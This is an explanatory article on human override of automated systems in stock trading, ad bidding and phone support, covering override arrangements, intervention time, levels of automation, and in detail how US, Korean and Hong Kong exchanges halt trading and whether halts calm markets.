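# Human override of automated systems in stock trading, ad bidding and telephone support

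## What an override point is and what it needs to work

Human override is the ability of people to stop, correct, take over or undo what an automated system does. People need it in stock trading, online ad buying and telephone support, where computers do much of the routine work without anyone approving each step. People are still responsible for the results, and how much they can do about a fault depends on where in the process they can step in and whether they do so in time.

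### Three automated systems

A stock exchange keeps an electronic order book for each share, which lists the unfilled offers to buy and sell. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, while a market order trades immediately at the best price available (*Learning to Classify and Imitate Trading Agents in Continuous Double Auction Markets*, 2021). A program called the matching engine pairs incoming orders with waiting ones, best price first and, at equal prices, oldest first. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example in which an order arrives to buy 2,000 Microsoft shares at no more than $24.08 each. The engine matches 1,700 of them with sell orders at that price or lower, and the order for the remaining 300 stays in the book as the new best offer to buy. According to *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022), the matching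 rules allow only one outcome at each moment for any given sequence of orders. So when trading goes wrong, the engine is often working as designed. For example, a firm's faulty program may send orders that nobody intended, and the engine fills them. Or a wave of selling may use up the waiting buy orders, and the price falls far below what traders thought the share was worth a minute earlier.

An ad auction sells the space on a web page, or beside a list of search results, while the page loads. Software acting for each advertiser submits a bid, the platform ranks the bids (often weighing each by how likely the user is to click), and the winner's ad appears. This takes a fraction of a second, and a large campaign may enter millions of auctions a day, so hardly anyone sets the bids by hand. The advertiser supplies a budget and a goal, such as a target cost per sale, and an algorithm estimates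 what each view is worth. Errors mostly waste money. If the advertiser's website counts every sale twice, the algorithm will overvalue the views that lead to sales and bid too much for them, though each bid looks reasonable on its own. The algorithm can also stop bidding, which is easy to miss because the only sign is that the ads no longer appear.

An automated phone agent turns the caller's speech into text, works out what the caller wants, composes an answer and speaks it in a synthetic voice. Many now use a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing, to interpret the request and compose the answer. Some can also change a booking or issue a refund in the company's records. Faults include mishearing an account number, stating a refund policy that the company does not have, and repeating the same steps without ever connecting the caller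 to a person. The caller may lose a good deal on a single call even if the company loses little, and the same flaw can affect hundreds of calls at once.

### Four arrangements

An override point is a place in an automated process where a person, or a rule meant to give people time, can stop, correct, take over or reverse the process. It is narrower than human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override a system. A screen of charts helps with monitoring, but it is part of an override point only if the person looking at it can change something.

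The usual phrase for all this, "human in the loop", is too broad, because it covers four quite different arrangements. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that people increasingly use the phrase to suggest a safety that the systems now in wide use do not have, much as "greenwashing" suggests a concern for the environment.

**A person approves each action before it happens.** This person is *in the loop*. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person to a gate because the process produces no decision without their contribution. This arrangement gives the tightest control but is the slowest. Control weakens when cases arrive quickly, because people start approving them without judging them, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. A person who does this is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense but provides no oversight.

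**A person watches and can stop the system.** The system acts without waiting for approval, and the person is *on the loop*. Most of the time the watcher does nothing, and the output is the same as if nobody were watching. Baum and Laux still regard this attentive inaction as a large part of oversight, because the watcher would have responded to a bad output. But until a fault occurs, the records don't show whether the watcher was paying attention.

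**A rule stops the system so that people have time to think.** One example is the circuit breaker, an exchange rule that halts trading automatically when prices move by a preset amount. Nobody at the exchange decides that the market needs a pause. People use their judgement earlier, when they choose the threshold, and again during the halt. Baum and Laux treat setting limits in advance as a separate form of control. Their example is the emergency brake of a self-driving car, which acts too fast for anyone inside to correct it, though a person may be able to adjust beforehand how readily it triggers. They add that people must be able to review how the limit performed and revise it, since a threshold that nobody can revise is just part of the machine's design.

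**A person reverses the result afterwards.** An exchange cancels trades, an ad platform credits a charge, or a company repays a customer. This differs from stopping the system in real time because the action has already taken effect, regardless of how much time has passed. It also differs from learning, since a weekly review of calls may improve next week's answers but doesn't help last week's callers unless somebody contacts them. Reversal requires a record of what the system did, and often authority over a third party, since the other side of a mistaken trade may want it to stand.

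All four can exist in each of the three systems, as these typical forms show.

| Arrangement | Stock trading | Ad bidding | Phone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves | A trader confirms a large order before it leaves the firm | A manager accepts a suggested budget increase | An employee signs off a refund above a set sum |
| A person watches | Risk staff can cancel a program's open orders and block new ones | A campaign manager can pause the campaign | A supervisor listens in and can take the call |
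| A rule stops the system | A circuit breaker halts trading | A spending cap pauses the campaign | Repeated failures to understand send the caller to a person |
| A person reverses | The exchange cancels mistaken trades | The platform credits wrongful charges | Staff correct the account and repay the caller |

Combining individual approval with monitoring is normal and probably wise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with individual approval only above a certain value or for vulnerable people, and monitoring for the rest. Asking whether a system has a human in the loop is therefore often the wrong question, because the answer can differ from one decision to the next. A phone agent may need permission to refund $500 but not to tell a caller that no refund is due, although the refusal may cost the caller just as much.

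### The time a correction takes

A correction takes six steps. A person or an alarm must first detect a problem. People then diagnose the cause, decide what to do and act. The system has to reach a safe state, and eventually somebody has to restart it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a similar cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and much of its framework concerns what can be missing in that process.

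Detection is harder when the signs of a problem are hidden, late or scattered over several systems. Even a prompt sign may be ambiguous: a jump in ad spending can be a fault or the first hour of a successful sale, so the person watching needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from unusual ones. Diagnosis requires people who can read the signs correctly. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill and willingness among the requirements for the decision, along with coordination when several people share responsibility. Willingness depends partly on incentives, since an employee whose manager counts completed cases has a reason not to hold any up. Finally, the action must be available when it is needed, and its consequences must be acceptable. Staff may be unwilling to press a button that shuts down every campaign of a large advertiser, even if the button works perfectly.

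The safe state is the condition a system is in once it has stopped: a closed order book, a paused campaign, a caller connected to a person. It is only relatively safe. While the book is closed, shareholders who need cash cannot sell. A paused campaign brings in no customers, and a caller transferred to a forty-minute queue still has nobody to talk to. Restarting also carries risks, especially if the fault is still there. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review of older research on automation and accidents, names the restart procedure as a part of design that rarely gets attention. It also describes a 1985 Swedish study of factory accidents in which a quarter of the accidents occurred while workers were correcting a deviation. Case studies from that research point to haste and poor information about the state of the machine. Factory injuries are very different from advertising losses,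 but the findings show that people make new mistakes while correcting a problem.

For an override by a person to succeed, the first four steps have to fit into the time available:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time until the damage becomes unacceptable

The left side is the *intervention time*, which runs from the start of the fault until the correction takes effect. It includes any delay before the alarm, so a team that responds within a minute of being alerted may still have a long intervention time.

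In a hypothetical case, a bidding system develops a fault and overspends $2,000 a minute. Staff need 10 minutes to detect the fault, 15 to diagnose it, 5 to decide what to do and 1 to act, so the advertiser loses $62,000 over 31 minutes. An automatic cap that stops the campaign once the overspending reaches $5,000 would trip after 2.5 minutes.

If $5,000 is also the most the advertiser can accept, the staff are about twelve times too slow. A stop button that cut the action from a minute to a second would save less than $2,000. Instant detection would save $20,000 but still leave a loss of $42,000. At their current pace, the staff could keep the loss to $5,000 only if the overspending ran at about $161 a minute or less. The alternative is to stop the campaign first and diagnose the problem later, as the cap does. People still need 15 minutes to find the cause, but during that time the advertiser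 loses sales from the paused campaign instead of overspending.

The cap depends on current figures. If the spending data arrive three minutes late, it trips after 5.5 minutes, when $11,000 has been spent. It also measures only how much is spent, not whether the spending is working, so it will sometimes stop a campaign that was doing well. Whoever sets the threshold has to balance false stops against late ones. An exchange faces the same choice when it sets the price move that halts trading.

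Damage seldom grows as steadily as in this example. Losses in a falling market can accelerate, leaving less time to intervene while people are still trying to understand what is happening. In telephone support, the time available may be the length of one call, or even one sentence if the caller acts on a false assurance. Some intervals are also far shorter than human reaction time, and in those cases no amount of staffing or training can satisfy the condition.

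### Levels of automation

Engineers have an older way of describing how much a system leaves to people. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of levels of automation. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that it gave no guidance on design, and Sheridan replied in the same book that it was never intended to.

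Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the widely used ten-level version of the automation scale in 2000, and Gawron reprints it. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before going ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, but does so only on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores people altogether.

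The matching engine of an exchange sits at about level 7, since it executes a trade and then reports it to both sides. Ad bidding is closer to level 8, because the advertiser can call up reports, usually of totals, but is not notified of each bid. A phone agent is harder to place because its level depends on the task. It works at level 5 when an employee has to approve a refund, and at level 8 when it answers a question and files a transcript that staff may or may not read. If the agent judges when a call needs a person, it comes close to level 9, because staff learn of a problem only when the software has classified it as one. Callers can bypass that judgement if they can ask for a person at any time.

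The scale has two limits for describing overrides. Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 looks like any other increment, though it changes the person's role from approving actions to vetoing them. The scale also grades the computer's authority over an action, so it has no level for a rule that halts the computer or for a reversal the next day. For example, an exchange stays at level 7 with or without a circuit breaker.

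*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses a scale, roughly following the one for self-driving cars, that sorts systems by how ready a person must be to intervene. Under partial autonomy, operators monitor the system throughout and must be prepared to intervene immediately. Under conditional autonomy, they may attend to other things but must respond when the system prompts them. Under high autonomy, they can leave the system alone within set circumstances. A trading desk watching its own programs fits the first description, and call-centre staff who wait for transfers fit the second. An advertiser who checks a campaign once a day is treating the bidding system as highly autonomous, whether or not it is reliable enough to be left alone.

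## How exchanges halt trading

Exchange rulebooks usually set in advance the percentage price move that halts trading and the number of minutes the halt lasts. The United States has one rule for the whole market and another for single shares, while South Korea and Hong Kong have different rules on what to stop and for how long. People do most of their work after trading has stopped, though in a few cases they also decide whether to stop it.

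### The US market-wide circuit breaker

The US circuit breaker depends on the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large American companies. It has three levels, at falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent from the previous day's close. After a close of 6,000, the next day's thresholds would be:

| Level | Fall | Index value | From 9:30 a.m. until 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. until the 4:00 p.m. close |
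|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. If the index drops to 5,580 at 10:00 a.m., trading stops for 15 minutes. If the index then recovers to 5,700 and falls through 5,580 again at noon, trading continues, and the next halt comes only at 5,220. The 3:25 cut-off allows a larger fall without a halt. An index could slide from 5,600 to 4,850 between 3:30 and 3:50, which would leave it down 19 percent on the day, and trading would continue throughout.

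A share has one listing exchange but usually trades on many others, so a halt has to reach all of them. The halt starts with the securities information processors, the computer systems that combine prices from every exchange into one public feed. According to Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*, the processors declare the halt and send a message to the whole market, and each listing exchange then halts its own shares. The exchange operator Cboe does so as soon as it receives the message, according to its *U.S. Market Wide Circuit Breaker FAQ* (2025). Options on the shares also stop trading, and NYSE cancels any options trade that occurs after the halt begins.

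The order books stay partly open during the halt. At the listing exchange, traders can enter new orders for the reopening and change or cancel old ones. NYSE cancels waiting orders that other traders can't see. NYSE's exchanges reject most new orders in shares listed elsewhere, but pass market orders on to the listing exchange. This gathers buyers and sellers in one place to set a single reopening price.

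Exchanges resume trading through a reopening auction. The exchange collects orders and then executes as many as it can at one price, instead of matching each order as it arrives. Nasdaq publishes the imbalance between buy and sell orders throughout the 15-minute halt, so a fund that sees heavy selling can bid before the price is final.

Nasdaq also limits how far the auction price can move. It sets a collar from 5 percent below the last sale price to 5 percent above it, and extends the halt by five minutes if the likely auction price is outside the collar or if market orders on one side remain unmatched. Each extension widens the collar by another 5 percent, but only in the direction the orders are pushing the price. For example, if a share last sold for $100 and the waiting orders would produce a price of $88, the first collar runs from $95 to $105, so the auction can't take place after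 15 minutes. After 20 minutes the lower limit is $90, which is still too high. After 25 minutes it is $85, and the share can reopen at $88. The halt therefore lasts at least 15 minutes, and may last longest for the shares under the most pressure.

Late in the day, there may not be enough time for a reopening auction. If a halt begins at 3:24 p.m., the earliest possible reopening is 3:39, and two extensions delay it to 3:49. NYSE holds no reopening auctions after 3:50, so a share still closed by then waits for the closing auction.

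Exchanges introduced the rule after Black Monday, October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of large companies, lost more than a fifth of its value. The 1988 version stopped trading for one hour after a 250-point fall in the Dow and for two hours after a 400-point fall, according to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* A fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as an index rises, and the present rule avoids this problem by using percentages. Exchanges have used the current design since 2013, and it first halted trading in March 2020, while it was still a pilot programme. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, approved it as a permanent rule in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2022).

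On March 16, 2020, the opening auctions put the index 7 percent below the previous close, so the market halted almost as soon as it opened and then held a second round of auctions. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, calls this an unnecessary delay and proposes measuring losses from the opening auction instead, with thresholds of perhaps 4, 8 and 12 percent. That would avoid the second round of auctions, but it would give up some protection against large overnight losses, because a market that opened 7 percent down could fall nearly 11 percent in all before its first halt.

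### Korea's circuit breaker and sidecar

For a first-level trading halt in South Korea, the country's main index, the Kospi, must fall at least 8 percent from the previous close and stay down by at least that much for one minute, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi tracks U.S. stocks to tank nearly 9% after opening*. All trading stops for 20 minutes, during which traders can cancel orders but can't enter new ones. A 10-minute auction at a single price follows, and then continuous trading resumes.

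The one-minute condition prevents a brief dip from triggering a halt, but it also lets trading continue for another minute in a real crash. During a halt, American traders can enter orders for the reopening from the first minute, whereas for 20 minutes Korean traders can only cancel existing orders. Cancelling protects them from trading on orders they no longer want, but nobody can add a bid until the auction period begins.

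On a Friday in November 2026, the Kospi opened 2.2 percent down and had fallen 8.5 percent by 9:03 a.m., when the halt began. The halt lasted 20 minutes and the auction that followed lasted ten, so continuous trading would have resumed at about 9:33. At 9:34 a second Korean rule, the *sidecar*, took effect on the same market.

A sidecar stops only program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once. It exists because program trading can spread a fall in stock index futures to shares. A stock index future is a contract that fixes a price today for the value of an index on a later date. If the future becomes cheaper than the shares in the index, programs can profit by buying the future and selling the shares. This selling lowers share prices within moments, even if no shareholder has changed their mind about any company.

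Korea's sidecar rule suspends program orders for five minutes if futures on the Kospi 200, an index of 200 large shares, move by 5 percent or more and stay there for a minute (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). The suspension applies only to orders in the direction of the move, so a fall blocks program selling but not program buying. The Kosdaq version requires both a 6 percent move in futures and a 3 percent move in the index. Individual investors can still trade shares, and the futures market stays open. Korea's two markets had used sidecars 72 times in 2026 by the end of July. Critics told Lee that investors may hurry to trade before the threshold is reached, which is one form of the magnet effect.

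The United States once had a sidecar too. Lee reports that it adopted one in 1988, when program trading took much of the blame for Black Monday, and dropped it in 1999 after the SEC found that trading halts could undermine *price discovery*, the process by which buying and selling bring prices into line with what people know. A sidecar can do this because it blocks programs whether they are spreading panic or accurate news from futures to shares. During the five minutes that programs are blocked, an investor who buys shares may pay a price that doesn't yet reflect news already included in futures prices.

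### Price bands for single shares

A single share can collapse while the S&P 500 barely moves. To handle this, US exchanges use a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a lower and an upper price band for each share and prevents trades outside them. According to the SEC's 2019 order on the plan, the exchanges proposed it in 2011, after the previous year's flash crash, to replace an earlier set of single-stock circuit breakers. Those breakers stopped trading in a share only after its price had moved too far.

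The bands surround a reference price, which the information processors calculate. According to an NYSE fact sheet, the first reference price each day is normally the opening price, and after that it is the arithmetic mean of the trades in the preceding five minutes. The bands move only if the new mean differs from the old reference price by at least 1 percent and the old price has been in effect for at least 30 seconds, according to CertFuel, a site that prepares people for financial licensing exams.

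The width depends on the share's tier and its closing price on the day before. Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, along with some exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a share. Nearly everything else is in Tier 2. Cboe lists these percentages:

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
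| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day for all Tier 1 shares and for Tier 2 shares at or below $3.

A Tier 1 share with a reference price of $100 has bands of $95 and $105. If bad news leads sellers to cut their prices until the lowest offer on any exchange is $95, the share enters a *limit state*. Nobody can sell for less, but for the next 15 seconds buyers can still take the shares on offer at $95. If they take all of them, or the sellers withdraw, normal trading continues. If any of those offers remain after 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading everywhere for five minutes. The same happens in reverse if the highest bid rises to $105.

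A trading program can respond within fifteen seconds, but a person has little chance of finding out why the price has dropped in that time. This division between programs and people seems deliberate. The notice in the Federal Register (2013) distinguishes mistaken trades and momentary shortages of buyers or sellers, which the bands should prevent, from more fundamental price changes, which the pauses should accommodate. If a clumsy order has pushed the price down, buyers will probably clear the $95 offers quickly. If the company is worth less than $95, they won't, and trading then needs to pause so that the share can find a new price.

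Because the reference price is a moving average, the Limit Up-Limit Down bands follow a share down as it falls. If the reference price drops to $98, for example, the bands move to $93.10 and $102.90. The rule catches sudden moves, but a share can lose a fifth of its value in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough. The market-wide circuit breaker compares every price with the previous close, so it catches large moves regardless of their speed. Neither rule identifies whether a price is wrong.

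Hong Kong's exchange also responds to sudden price moves, but without stopping trading. Lee describes its Volatility Control Mechanism, which applies to major stocks and starts when an order would execute at a price too far from the price five minutes earlier. For the next five minutes, the stock can trade only within a set price band. American stocks, by contrast, trade within price bands all day, and trading in a stock stops if its price remains stuck at the edge of its band.

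The Hong Kong design gives people time to reconsider, while those who need to trade can still do so if they find someone willing to trade at a permitted price. Its weakness is that if everyone agrees a share is now worth less than the lower limit, sellers cannot find buyers even though the market is open, and there is no auction to collect orders and set a new price.

### What people do during a halt

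Because the rule determines when trading stops, people can spend the 15 minutes of a Level 1 halt diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do next.

Exchange staff handle the restart. NYSE announces when shares will begin to reopen, and assigns each share on its main exchange to a designated market maker, a trading firm with special duties in that share. This firm can run the reopening auction electronically, or manually if conditions require human judgement. In a manual auction, a person looks at the orders and picks a price, and the auction must fill every buy order above that price and every sell order below it. NYSE warns that manual auctions may not take place exactly when the 15 minutes end.

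This is probably the clearest case of human control in the procedure, whereas Nasdaq's collars widen by formula. A market maker can keep a share closed for a few more minutes because a large buyer is still deciding. The formula can't allow for that, but it applies equally to every share and doesn't depend on one firm's skill. NYSE also has an automatic fallback. When it closed its trading floor in March 2020, market makers could still run auctions electronically, and NYSE (2020) explained that the exchange's own system would reopen any share they didn't.

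Other market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, use the time to recalculate their prices and decide how much risk they want when trading resumes. Brokers explain the halt to customers and change orders on their behalf. Investors have to decide whether to leave their existing orders in the book. NYSE keeps market orders that hadn't executed before the halt, and Nasdaq keeps waiting orders unless the customer cancels them. If someone enters a market order to sell when the stock is at around $100 and is away from the screen during the halt, the auction may sell the shares for $88.

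Some halts begin only if a person decides to call them. When a share stays in a limit state for 15 seconds, the listing exchange must pause trading in it. But a share can also be in a *straddle state*, in which the best price on one side is outside the bands but the other side hasn't reached a limit. In the $100 example, the highest bid might be $94 and the lowest offer $95.50. The bid is too low to trade, and no seller has come down to $95, so the 15-second clock doesn't start. The listing exchange may then declare a pause but doesn't have to. A footnote in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) distinguishes this optional pause from the mandatory one.

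Regulators have wider powers, which the law firm Sidley summarised during the market turmoil of March 2020. The SEC can suspend trading in a single security for up to 10 days. It can suspend trading on all exchanges for up to 90 days if it notifies the President and the President doesn't disapprove. It can also issue and renew emergency orders. The President can end a 90-day suspension or an emergency order. An exchange can suspend a share listed on it under its own rules if it promptly tells the SEC, and the futures regulator can order futures exchanges to act in an emergency. These powers suit a suspected fraud, a terrorist attack or a failure of the system that settles trades, but they require consultation and a formal decision, so they are of little use against a crash that takes minutes.

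### Outside regular hours

The market-wide circuit breaker and the daytime bands apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m. But investors can buy and sell shares before and after those hours, and futures on the S&P 500 trade through most of the night.

Futures exchanges have their own limits. In March 2020, according to Sidley, certain stock index futures had the same daytime limits as the share market, at falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent, but overnight they had a limit of 5 percent in either direction. The overnight limit restricted prices without halting trading. If futures closed at 6,000, traders could still buy and sell them overnight at 5,700, but not below.

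Futures on the S&P 500 reached that limit several times in March 2020. SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the shares in the index, had no such limit and kept falling. Optiver found a gap of more than 2 percent between the two, which normally move together. SPY's share of the combined trading rose from its usual 4 percent to about 20 percent, because investors who could use the fund instead of futures did so. When the limit lifted at the start of regular trading, futures dropped to the level SPY had already reached. The limit had only delayed the fall, and meanwhile it shut out investors who relied on futures to protect against losses. Optiver makes its money by trading and would naturally like markets to stay open, but it objects mainly to halting one product and not the other. It proposed a 10-minute halt and a five-minute auction for overnight futures, coordinated with the share market.

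The gap matters more as share trading extends into the night. The SEC has conditionally approved plans by five exchanges (24X, Cboe EDGX, MEMX, Nasdaq and NYSE Arca) to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026). A new session from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. was due to start on December 6, 2026. Until then, night trading was limited to a few alternative venues. SEC staff put it at about 0.9 percent of total share volume, though it had more than quadrupled in a year. Thin trading is a reason for stronger protection, because a modest order can move the price a long way when few other orders are waiting.

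Most of the industry seems to have wanted some protection. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) reports that 74 percent of the member firms it polled favoured extending the price bands to all open hours. MEMX doubted whether halts would be necessary or helpful alongside fixed bands. The rule that the SEC approved in August 2026 takes much the same approach, with wide, fixed bands and no automatic pauses.

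The overnight bands use two reference prices, the official close and the last sale of a standard-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher. If a share closes at $100 and falls to $90 by 7:45 after the company reports poor results, it can trade overnight between $72 and $120. With the close as the only reference, the lower limit would have been $80, only $10 below the 7:45 price. For shares that closed at $1 or more, each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price, so a $10 share can trade between $7 and $13. Funds that multiply the daily movement of an index get proportionally wider bands.

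The overnight bands, unlike the daytime ones, stay fixed all night. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges said that fixed bands were simpler, that existing night venues already used 20 percent, and that the information processors were busy with other upgrades. They conceded that the bands might hold back legitimate price changes but expected this to affect only a minority of shares. They described the arrangement as temporary. A second phase, based on data from the first months of trading, should bring moving bands more like the daytime ones.

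The overnight protection ends at 4:00 a.m. because many companies publish their results between then and the opening, and the exchanges wanted prices to respond freely. That aim is reasonable, but the resulting timetable is strange. Shares have wide bands overnight, no bands under the plan from 4:00 to 9:30 a.m., when much of the news arrives, and narrower bands with automatic pauses during the day. The plan also sets no bands in the hours after the 4:00 p.m. close. The S&P 500 circuit breaker doesn't operate overnight either. If every share fell 15 percent at 2:00 a.m., none would reach its band and the market would stay open. The circuit breaker would start operating only at 9:30, when a market still that far down would halt almost immediately, as it did on March 16, 2020.

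Staff at a listing exchange can still use their discretion to halt a share during the new overnight session, for example when traders keep sending orders outside the bands, which suggests that the bands are in the wrong place. A halted share can't reopen before 4:00 a.m., so a halt at 10:00 p.m. lasts at least six hours. The SEC sees an advantage in this because trading then resumes when more buyers and sellers are active. But the long closure also makes a mistaken halt more harmful, so staff may well wait for more certainty than they would need before a five-minute pause.

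Stock splits, mergers, changes of trading symbol and several other corporate events now trigger a compulsory overnight halt until 8:00 a.m., so night staff at exchanges no longer decide whether to stop trading in these cases. The listing exchange cannot decline such a halt, according to Cboe (2026). Without one, an automated system that missed a two-for-one split could respond to the lower price as if the stock had crashed, because the split halves the price of each share without changing what the company is worth.

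Any other intervention overnight depends on staff being present. Cboe will staff its trading desk throughout the night and keep its listing exchange's systems running so that it can still issue halts, although that exchange won't trade. Its overnight session won't accept market orders, which removes one common way of selling at a terrible price, but market makers won't have to quote prices. Brokers must arrange their own overnight staffing. Mondaq's *Overnight Equity Trading* (2026) advises them to test whether surveillance and escalation still work when the people normally responsible are asleep, and notes that alarms set for daytime volumes may be meaningless at night.

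## Whether trading halts calm markets

A trading halt gives people time to think but prevents them from trading. Economists disagree about which effect matters more, and about whether traders who expect a halt push prices down faster beforehand. For a long time they had very few cases to study, because the US market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading only once between 1988 and the start of 2020. It then stopped trading four times in ten days, and South Korea has since had many more halts.

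### The case for a halt

In a sudden fall, an investor can't easily tell whether others are selling because of bad news or because their programs are reacting to the price itself. A pause gives everyone time to find out. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) attributes a version of this argument to Greenwald and Stein (1991). If traders lack information, a halt can make more available and so improve their decisions to buy or sell.

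A halt also gives buyers time to arrive. The order book contains only the bids of people and programs that are currently active. A pension fund might want to buy at a 10 percent discount, but if its managers need half an hour to agree, then without a halt the price may fall well below that level before they bid.

Investors who have borrowed to buy shares have a more urgent need for time. They must keep their stake above a minimum percentage of the shares' value. If it drops below that, the broker makes a *margin call*, a demand for more cash, and sells some of the shares if the cash doesn't arrive. Suppose an investor holds $100,000 of shares, owes $60,000 on them and must keep a stake of at least 30 percent. After a 20 percent fall, the shares are worth $80,000 and the stake is $20,000, or 25 percent. Paying back $4,000 of the loan would bring the stake back to 30 percent. Otherwise the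 broker has to sell about $13,300 of shares into a falling market. A fifteen-minute halt may give the investor enough time to send the money.

The Brady Commission, the official inquiry into the 1987 crash, had a more basic reason for wanting halts. Trading had partly broken down during the crash anyway, and the commission thought planned interruptions were better than ones caused by chaos and system failure. This argument is probably weaker now that technology has improved. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), the exchanges cut the original halts of one and two hours to 30 and 60 minutes in 1996 because they and the brokers could by then handle large order imbalances more efficiently.

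### The case against

A halt prevents people from selling when they need to. Someone who has to meet a margin call in another market can't raise the money by selling shares, and a firm that has sold options can't adjust the shares it holds to offset the options' risk.

Halts also delay price discovery. If bad news makes shares worth 12 percent less, stopping at 7 percent only postpones the rest of the fall, and in the meantime nobody knows the right price. In October 2020, CME, the main US exchange for stock index futures, adopted a partial remedy that an industry task force had suggested earlier that year. Futures now reopen 10 minutes into a Level 1 or Level 2 halt, five minutes before shares can, so the people setting prices in the share auctions can use futures prices as a guide. CME also widened its overnight limit on these futures from 5 to 7 percent, matching the first threshold for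 shares.

The most disputed objection is the *magnet effect*, the acceleration of prices towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt. If the market has fallen 6 percent and will close once the fall reaches 7, an investor who had planned to sell in the afternoon has a reason to sell now. If many people do this, they cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Chen, Petukhov and Wang define the effect as the price being more likely to reach the threshold within a given time than it would be without a circuit breaker. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe the same day without the rule, and prices may fall faster as they approach a threshold because the news is getting worse.

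### A model of the magnet effect

One way around this problem is to model a market with and without a circuit breaker. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, and the paper's 2017 draft describes the basic version of the model in detail.

Two groups of investors trade one stock, which pays a single dividend at the end of the day. They see the same news but disagree about how fast the dividend will grow. The optimists therefore borrow from the pessimists to buy more of the stock than their own money covers. Both groups value wealth on a logarithmic scale, so each further dollar matters less to them than the last, and they won't accept any risk of losing everything. If the price falls by a preset fraction of its starting value, the market closes for the rest of the day.

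Without a circuit breaker, the price lies between what the two groups think the stock is worth. The draft's pricing equation can be rearranged as

1/S = w/S₁ + (1 − w)/S₂

where S is the price, S₁ is what it would be if the optimists owned everything, S₂ is what it would be if the pessimists did, and w is the optimists' share of all wealth. For example, if the two valuations are $100 and $90 and the optimists have 80 percent of the wealth, the stock trades at about $97.80.

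Now suppose the market is about to close. Once it does, the optimists can't sell if more bad news arrives, but they will still owe the money they borrowed. Enough bad news would wipe them out, so they have to sell stock to pay off their loans before the close. The only possible buyers are the pessimists, who won't pay more than $90. The price at the close is therefore $90, even though the pessimists have only a fifth of the wealth.

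The optimists see the closure coming and start selling earlier, so the price doesn't drop by nearly $8 all at once. This early selling raises volatility near the threshold. Bad news lowers the price because the dividend will be smaller, and lowers it again because a closure has become more likely and the optimists cut their borrowing further. Larger price swings in turn make the price more likely to hit the threshold. The effect is stronger early in the day, when a closure would last longer.

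The threat of closure also has a stronger effect when pessimists are scarce, which surprised Chen and his co-authors. If pessimists held 80 percent of the wealth in the example, the stock would already trade at about $91.80, and the threat could lower the price by less than $2. A circuit breaker therefore does the most damage in a market where optimists hold most of the wealth and many of them have borrowed.

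Whether the model market looks calmer depends on the measure. In the 2017 draft, a tighter threshold reduces the typical gap between the day's highest and lowest prices and makes the largest gaps rarer, but it can also considerably raise typical volatility within the day.

Two features of the basic model bias it against halts. It closes the market for the whole day, whereas a 15-minute halt carries much less danger of being stuck with a loan. It also leaves out panic, missing information and temporary shortages of buyers, so a halt has no problem to solve. Chen and his co-authors chose this starting point to isolate the harm halts do, and the draft finds only a loss of welfare. The 2024 version allows for a gain, depending on why investors trade, which an exchange can't tell from its order book. A halt makes investors worse off if they trade mainly to share risk, as when someone close to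 retirement sells to someone who can wait out a bad decade. It can make them better off if they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs, because it limits the bets they can make.

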